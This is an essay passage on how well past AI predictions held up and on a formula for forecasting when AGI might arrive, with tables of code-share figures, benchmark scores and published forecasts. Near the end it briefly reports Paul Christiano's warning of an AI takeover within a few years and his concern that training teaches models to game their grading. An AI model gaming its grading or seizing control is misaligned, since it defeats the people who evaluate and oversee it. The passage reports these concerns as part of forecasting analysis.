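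General-purpose models can attempt any image, but they did badly at first. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) gave 50 difficult cases to specialists, trainees and five leading models. The specialists diagnosed 83% correctly, the trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* later reported a score of 57% for the newer model. A harder 2026 version also tests whether models leave a case to a person when they should, and The Decoder reports that many gave wrong diagnoses with full confidence. Alibaba published a general medical-imaging model in *Science* in September, according to Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026), so the gap with specialists may be closing as the ten years in Hinton's prediction end.

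Driverless cars followed a similar course. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none by the end of 2020. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and by April 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. Anyone who concluded from Musk's failure that the technology did not work was also wrong.

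Amodei's promise had the shortest deadline. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He did not say whose code he meant, and whether he was right depends heavily on that.

| Whose code | When | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, merged code | October 2025 | Roughly 50% |
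| Anthropic | January 2026 | 70% to 90% |
| Anthropic, merged code | May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Google, new code | April 2026 | 75% |
| Over 500 organisations, merged code | Early 2026 | About 30% |
| 15,000 professional developers | May to July 2026 | About 47% |

The October estimate comes from Redwood Research, which judged the prediction false even for Amodei's own company in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. The two later Anthropic figures come from Fortune (2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The Google figure comes from EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The broader figures are developers' own estimates, from DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* and JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). JetBrains counts only code that agents wrote entirely. Adding code that people wrote with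 some AI help would raise its figure to about three quarters, still below 90% nearly a year after the deadline.

Amodei's prediction was wrong on the most natural reading, and even on the most generous one it came true late. In *Claim Chowder* (2026), a follow-up on Daring Fireball, a technology blogger judged it less harshly. He had marked the date in his calendar expecting a laugh, but when the day came he thought the prediction was more oversimplified than wrong. Amodei was certainly right about the direction, since Claude's share at Anthropic had been in the low single digits before February 2025.

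The prediction was also less important than it sounded. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Amodei made a more consequential prediction at the same event. He was 70% or 80% confident that in two to four years, or between March 2027 and March 2029, AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any remote work that people do.

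### How long the hard tests lasted

People who write AI tests also make predictions, because they choose questions they expect to stay hard. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished research-level mathematics problems. Terence Tao thought the hardest would "resist AIs for several years at least". Epoch AI added an even harder tier in July 2025, on which the best model scored about 5%. 量子位 reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish the best models.

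Humanity's Last Exam stayed difficult for models only a little longer. Long Phan and colleagues reported in January 2025 that the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. The later model could use tools, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but tools cannot explain most of such a large gap. The test's makers have also issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it.

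Critics reply that a saturated test shows only that developers could train for its tasks. They have some reason to suspect this of FrontierMath, because OpenAI paid for the hardest tier and could see the answers to 28 of that tier's original 48 problems. But Epoch AI held back the other 20, and a model could hardly score 97.6% without solving most of those too. The open conjectures that AI settled in 2026 also had no known answers to train on.

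The reply is stronger if it means training for a kind of task rather than for a particular test. Both tests consist of precise questions with answers that are easy to mark, which suits reinforcement learning. Fable 5.2 did well on Humanity's Last Exam but not on Epoch AI's office tasks. A forecaster can conclude that models will probably do well on any test in this format within a year or two, whatever its subject, but not that they will be able to do a job that soon.

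### Can anyone predict a new ability?

If abilities appear without warning, we should expect both sides to have a poor record of predicting them. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of apparent cases. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For instance, small versions of GPT-3 could hardly ever add three-digit numbers, but accuracy jumped at 13 billion parameters.

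Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump usually comes from how researchers score the models. For example, if a sum has an eight-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with independent probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁸.

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
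|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 6% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right one stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the sudden jump became a smooth rise. They also found that over 92% of the apparent sudden jumps in a large collection of tests appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

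This explains the jump, but the jump still matters. A payroll program with one wrong digit is wrong, so an employer cares about the right-hand column. The reply does offer a way to see a jump coming, by watching partial credit before full success appears.

Later work suggests that small models can reliably predict the abilities of larger ones only when the gap in computing power is small. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on some coding problems from models trained with up to a thousand times less computing power. But when models had to judge whether a bet had been wise regardless of its outcome, larger ones had done steadily worse until GPT-4 got nearly every answer right. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) trained small models directly on a task and used the results to predict when the ability would appear in larger models, but this worked only up to about four times more computing power.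 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues (2025) re-examined published results and found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple scaling trend in only 39% of cases.

Developers also seem to find the pace of progress easier to predict than which abilities will advance first. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the overall pace had matched his expectations to within a year or two, but that he might not have predicted that coding would lead.

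### Assuming a fixed set of skills

Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, concludes instead from the same history that anyone who extrapolates from it should expect AI to gain new skills. Most of AI's impressive abilities are in areas where it was useless five years earlier. In 2021 it could not do arithmetic reliably and could write only short snippets of code. Dickens notes that people often expect AI to get better at what it already does, such as coding and helping with research, but not to learn strategy or physical work. He argues that assuming a fixed set of skills is a strong prediction and needs its own evidence.

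He applies this to plans that assign one part of a project to AI and the rest to people. If the project takes several years, AI will probably be able to do some of the people's part before it ends. In 2023, for example, some people worked hard to become "LLM whisperers", who knew which wording got the best results. Within a couple of years, models understood ordinary requests well enough that this skill was of little use.

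Dickens is right about where the burden of proof lies, but his examples are all skills that AI did eventually gain. A sceptic could list skills that people have awaited for just as long and that AI still lacks, such as clearing a table in an unfamiliar house. Gaining many skills also does not prove that a method leads to AGI, as Dreyfus argued with his monkey analogy. Dickens says he cannot predict which skills will come next or in what order. His conclusion that AGI will arrive "before long", unless progress hits a wall or people stop it, has no date and so fails the same rule as Marcus's claim about a wall.

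### Famous failures and quiet successes

The predictions in the first table are there because people still argue about them, so they are a biased sample. Hinton's remark is famous because it was wrong. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz replied at the time that radiologists who use AI would replace those who do not, and far fewer people quote that. Optimists have also made correct predictions that got little attention. Phan and colleagues wrote that a score of 50% on Humanity's Last Exam was plausible by the end of 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy reached that level on the text-only questions in July.

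Lists of predictions fixed in advance avoid this problem. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores on several tests in June 2022. The forecasters expected 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems, where the best model scored 50%, and 57% on MMLU, where the best model scored 68%. Progress on recognising deliberately distorted images was slightly slower than they expected. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Two companies' systems achieved such a score in July 2025.

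Bolder forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of progress. The *AI 2027* team graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the speed in its scenario.

These lists support a smaller correction to optimistic forecasts than the famous failures do. The predictions by Hinton, Musk and Amodei all needed at least twice the time allowed, but three memorable mistakes don't justify doubling every optimist's date. Progress at 65% of the expected speed implies waits about one and a half times as long, which is a more reasonable adjustment for someone as bullish as the *AI 2027* team. Cautious forecasts of scores on checkable tests should be adjusted toward faster progress. No comparable list exists for dexterity or messy office work, so a forecaster has little basis for correcting either optimistic or cautious predictions about them.

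## Combining the estimates into a forecast

One formula combines the chance that current methods suffice with the time a new idea would need if they do not. Let *p* be the chance that current methods can reach AGI. *A*(*t*) is the chance that AGI arrives within *t* years if they can. *B*(*t*) is the chance that it arrives within *t* years if someone must first find a new idea and then turn it into a working system. Then

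Pr[AGI within *t* years] = *p* × *A*(*t*) + (1 − *p*) × *B*(*t*)

The result is a weighted average, so it always lies between *A* and *B*. Doubting current methods moves the forecast towards *B*, but the doubter still has to estimate *B*.

### A worked example

The inputs here are only illustrative. Suppose a skeptic thinks current methods have only a 10% chance of being enough to reach AGI, and that if they are enough, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within ten years. If they are not enough, she thinks AGI needs one new idea as big as the transformer, and that this idea would take two years to develop, which is near the fast end of the likely range of one to ten years.

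For AGI to arrive within ten years by this second route, the idea has to arrive within eight. The transformer is nine years old, so Lindy's law gives

*B*(10) = 8 / (9 + 8) = 8/17 ≈ 47%

and her overall forecast is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 50%

If the missing idea is as large as deep learning, which is 16 years old, *B* is 8/24 (33%) and the total is 38%.

Someone who is 90% sure that current methods will fail can still give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a decade. About five sixths of that 50% comes from cases where AGI needs a new idea.

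### Which assumptions matter most

Each row below changes one input of the transformer example and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Favourable value | Total | Unfavourable value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that current methods suffice (*p*) | 50% | 64% | 0% | 47% |
| Chance of AGI in ten years if they do (*A*) | 95% | 52% | 50% | 47% |
| Delay after invention | 1 year | 53% | 10 years | 8% |
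| Size of the missing idea | Extended reasoning (2024) | 80% | Networks with several layers (1967) | 19% |
| Number of missing ideas | One | 50% | Three | 17% |
| Share of large ideas that would do | All | 50% | One in ten | 15% |
| Chance that the idea already exists | 30% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

The two inputs that people argue about most, *p* and *A*, affect the forecast least here. The total equals *B* + *p* × (*A* − *B*), so *p* has a large effect only when the two routes have very different chances. In the example, raising *p* by ten percentage points adds about three points to the forecast, but it would add seven if three ideas were missing.

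The size, number and fit of the missing ideas matter much more. The 17% total for three ideas applies if researchers look for the next idea while developers are still working on the last one. If each search has to wait until the previous idea works, the total falls to 11%. The delay has a moderate effect until it gets long. A five-year delay still leaves a total of 40%, but a ten-year delay uses up the whole decade and leaves only the 8% from current methods.

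A forecaster who is unsure how many ideas are missing should average the results, weighting each by its probability. If she gives a 50% chance to one missing idea, 30% to two and 20% to three, the average is 37%.

In the debate that TsviBT published, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski disagree mainly about how many ideas are missing. Benson-Tilsen thinks that a strong mind needs many ideas about algorithms, that evolution found them through a very long search, and that people have few of them. Demski gives about even odds that AI will be rapidly improving itself without limit by 2029. He points to two changes of method in four years, chat training and reasoning training, and adds that researchers can keep retrying until something works. He also says that his median has ranged from a few years to several decades depending on who he had last talked to, which is understandable when estimates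 of the number of missing ideas differ so much.

A forecast below 5% requires more than doubt about current methods. With *A* at 80%, *p* has to be below about 6% even if the other route has no chance. Suppose a critic sets *p* at 2%. If she thinks one idea as large as the layered networks of 1967 is missing, her forecast is still 13%. It falls below 5% if she thinks AGI needs five transformer-sized ideas, or one that takes nearly ten years to develop. Two ideas are also enough if only one large idea in four could supply each of them. None of these assumptions is absurd, but each needs its own evidence, which the weaknesses of LLMs don't provide.

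### Common errors

The most common mistake is to treat *p* as the whole forecast. The doubter in the example would then report 8%, the part that comes from current methods, instead of 50%. Optimists can make the same mistake in reverse by treating 90% confidence in current methods as a 90% chance of AGI within ten years.

Another mistake is to read a share of survey respondents as a probability. In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents said scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI, but this does not mean that *p* is 24%. If every respondent had put the chance at 30%, all of them could have answered "unlikely".

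Even professional forecasters can confuse the share of experts expected to report an outcome with the probability of that outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after a critic objected (see the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, 2025). A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still have answered 23% if she expected that share of the panel to judge it rapid.

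A forecaster can count the same doubt twice without noticing. A critic might list learning on the job, adapting to change and learning from a few examples as three missing ideas. If a single method for learning quickly would supply all three, her forecast should be 50% instead of 17%. Someone who lowers *p* because models cannot learn on the job should not also lower *A* for that reason, since *A* already assumes that current methods can do everything AGI requires.

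A forecast that multiplies the chances of many necessary steps can easily come out too low if it ignores correlations between them, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. Two steps that each have a 50% chance of success have a 25% chance of both succeeding if they are independent, but a 50% chance if they always succeed or fail together. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the chances of many such steps in software, hardware and politics. A commenter objected that cheap operation of AGI and mass production of chips are strongly correlated. One of the paper's authors agreed, but replied that the 46% estimate for chip production already assumed success at the earlier steps. That is the right way to do the calculation, though it is hard to imagine each success vividly enough to raise the later estimates far enough.

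Finally, people often give a median without its spread. On the new-idea route in the example, the median wait is 11 years, but AGI has a 25% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 25% chance of taking more than 29. Someone planning a career or a law needs to know about both possibilities.

### How published forecasts treat the missing idea

Published forecasts are hard to compare because they date different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several events whose dates people call "timelines", including the first system with some particular ability, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and a visible takeover by AI. Forecasters also account for the possible need for a new idea in very different ways, and most don't mention it.

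**The AI Futures Project** gives the earliest dates. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which is a higher bar than AGI. They also extrapolated several trends to estimate when an earlier milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, would arrive. The share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and its employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028.

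These extrapolations add no time for discovering a missing idea. They work if current methods are enough, or if automated researchers would quickly find whatever is missing. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that evidence of faster AI research does not apply to the second step, from superhuman research to general ability. People who forecast later dates usually expect that step to be the difficult one, for example because it requires collecting data from other fields.

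Tadepalli also doubts the size of the speed-up. He calculates that if AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times faster, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. He says this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.2 was already useful, but it is a good reason to distrust the sevenfold figure.

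The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model, largely because the team expected less help from AI along the way. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model put the chance of the AI speed-up that the team inferred from METR's report in November below 4%.

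Some of this movement reflects a weakness in the method. The original model used METR's time horizons to forecast when coding would be automated. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knew how long a horizon this would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. A sceptic could raise the same doubts about the horizon needed for AGI.

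**Forecasting platforms** count any route to general AI, so their dates combine *A* and *B* without showing either separately. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) had an estimate of June 2033 in October 2025, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. By early December 2026, the estimate was April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. This shift of more than three years in fourteen months suggests that the forecasters now give more weight to current methods, or expect AI to speed up the search for new ones. The factors they list beside the question mostly concern funding, regulation, chips and power. Only one, whether AI can apply its training to unfamiliar situations, is closely related to whether current methods lack a necessary idea.

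The event being forecast is also unusual. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, requires one system to meet several criteria, including passing a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send images and audio and try to expose it as a machine. A system could pass this test and still be unable to run a project, or fail it despite doing most office work well.

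**Expert panels** give much later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a LEAP survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records on other questions, had a median of 2047.

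Headlines that give only "2050" leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Treated as one person's forecast, these figures imply a 20% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s. The worked example gives roughly the same forecast for someone who thinks three large ideas are missing. But LEAP sets a high bar for AGI, which must beat nine in ten professionals in every mostly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The panellists may therefore expect a long wait for reliability and lower costs as well as for new ideas.

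Experts also disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel has been too cautious about tasks with checkable answers. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, as Faisal reported. In spring 2026 the experts expected that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete tasks up to 3.4 hours long 80% of the time. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

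Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over 18 months. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. These errors are a reason to move LEAP's date earlier, but by less than their size suggests, because AGI also depends on work that nobody can check automatically.

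Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, described a possible takeover within 6 to 12 months. These forecasts don't give a date for AGI, because an AI might be able to take over while still failing at many ordinary jobs, and AGI might arrive without taking over. Christiano worries that today's training teaches models to game their grading, so his warning does not depend on people first finding a new idea.

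Patel's own change of mind is more relevant to the missing idea. A year earlier he expected AGI in a decade or two and saw continual learning as the main obstacle. Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

**Yarrow Bouchard** is at the other extreme. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, from November 2025, puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, and perhaps under 1 in 10,000. Bouchard argues at length that scaling will fail, but accepts that the missing knowledge might come soon or might take more than 100 years, and doesn't object to people saying they have no idea when AGI will arrive.

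Those two positions are hard to reconcile. If AGI had the same chance of arriving every year, a 1 in 10,000 chance over seven years would mean an average wait of 70,000 years. An average wait of 1,000 years would give a 0.7% chance over the same period, which is 70 times higher. The only other way to reach Bouchard's figure is to be almost certain that several ideas are missing or that development would take longer than seven years. One of the essay's reasons, that no LLM had produced a correct and novel idea in any technical field, also no longer holds, because several did so in mathematics in 2026.

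### What should change the estimate

Each of these observations would move a forecast for AGI at cognitive tasks.

| Observation | AGI should be expected | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that keeps updating its weights learns a job over six months about as well as new employees | Sooner | Raises *p*, or ends the wait for one missing idea |
| Time horizons on companies' own work grow as fast as METR's | Sooner | Raises *p* and *A* |
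| METR's horizons pass several hundred hours while 80% horizons on companies' own work stay under an hour | Later | Lowers *p* |
| A training run ten times larger brings little improvement | Later | Lowers *p* |
| A shortage of power or money postpones larger runs | Later | Lowers *A* but not *p* |
| AI invents a training method as good as a recent human one it has not seen | Sooner | Raises *B* by shortening the search and the development |
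| A JEPA or another alternative reasons as well as LLMs do | Sooner | Raises *B*, because one candidate idea now works |
| AI gains a missing ability and an unexpected gap appears behind it | Later | Lowers *B* by adding to the missing ideas |
| Companies or governments agree to slow development | Later | Lowers *A* and *B* |
| AI proves another famous conjecture | About the same | Likely whether or not an idea is missing |

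These changes differ greatly in size. Suppose the doubter in the worked example sees evidence that is twice as likely if current methods suffice as if they do not. Her *p* rises from 10% to 18%, but her total rises only from 50% to 53%. If researchers instead demonstrate the one idea she thinks is missing, only the development delay remains. With a 90% chance that development takes less than ten years, her total rises to 89%.

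Another year without a transformer-sized idea should also change her forecast slightly. Under Lindy's law, it lowers *B* from 8/17 to 8/18, and her forecast for the following ten years from 50% to 48%.

Outsiders may learn of a discovery late. Anthropic said it redacted information from METR's report because that information could help other AI developers move faster. A laboratory that had found the missing idea would have the same reason to keep it secret, so a forecaster should allow for the possibility that one has already found it.
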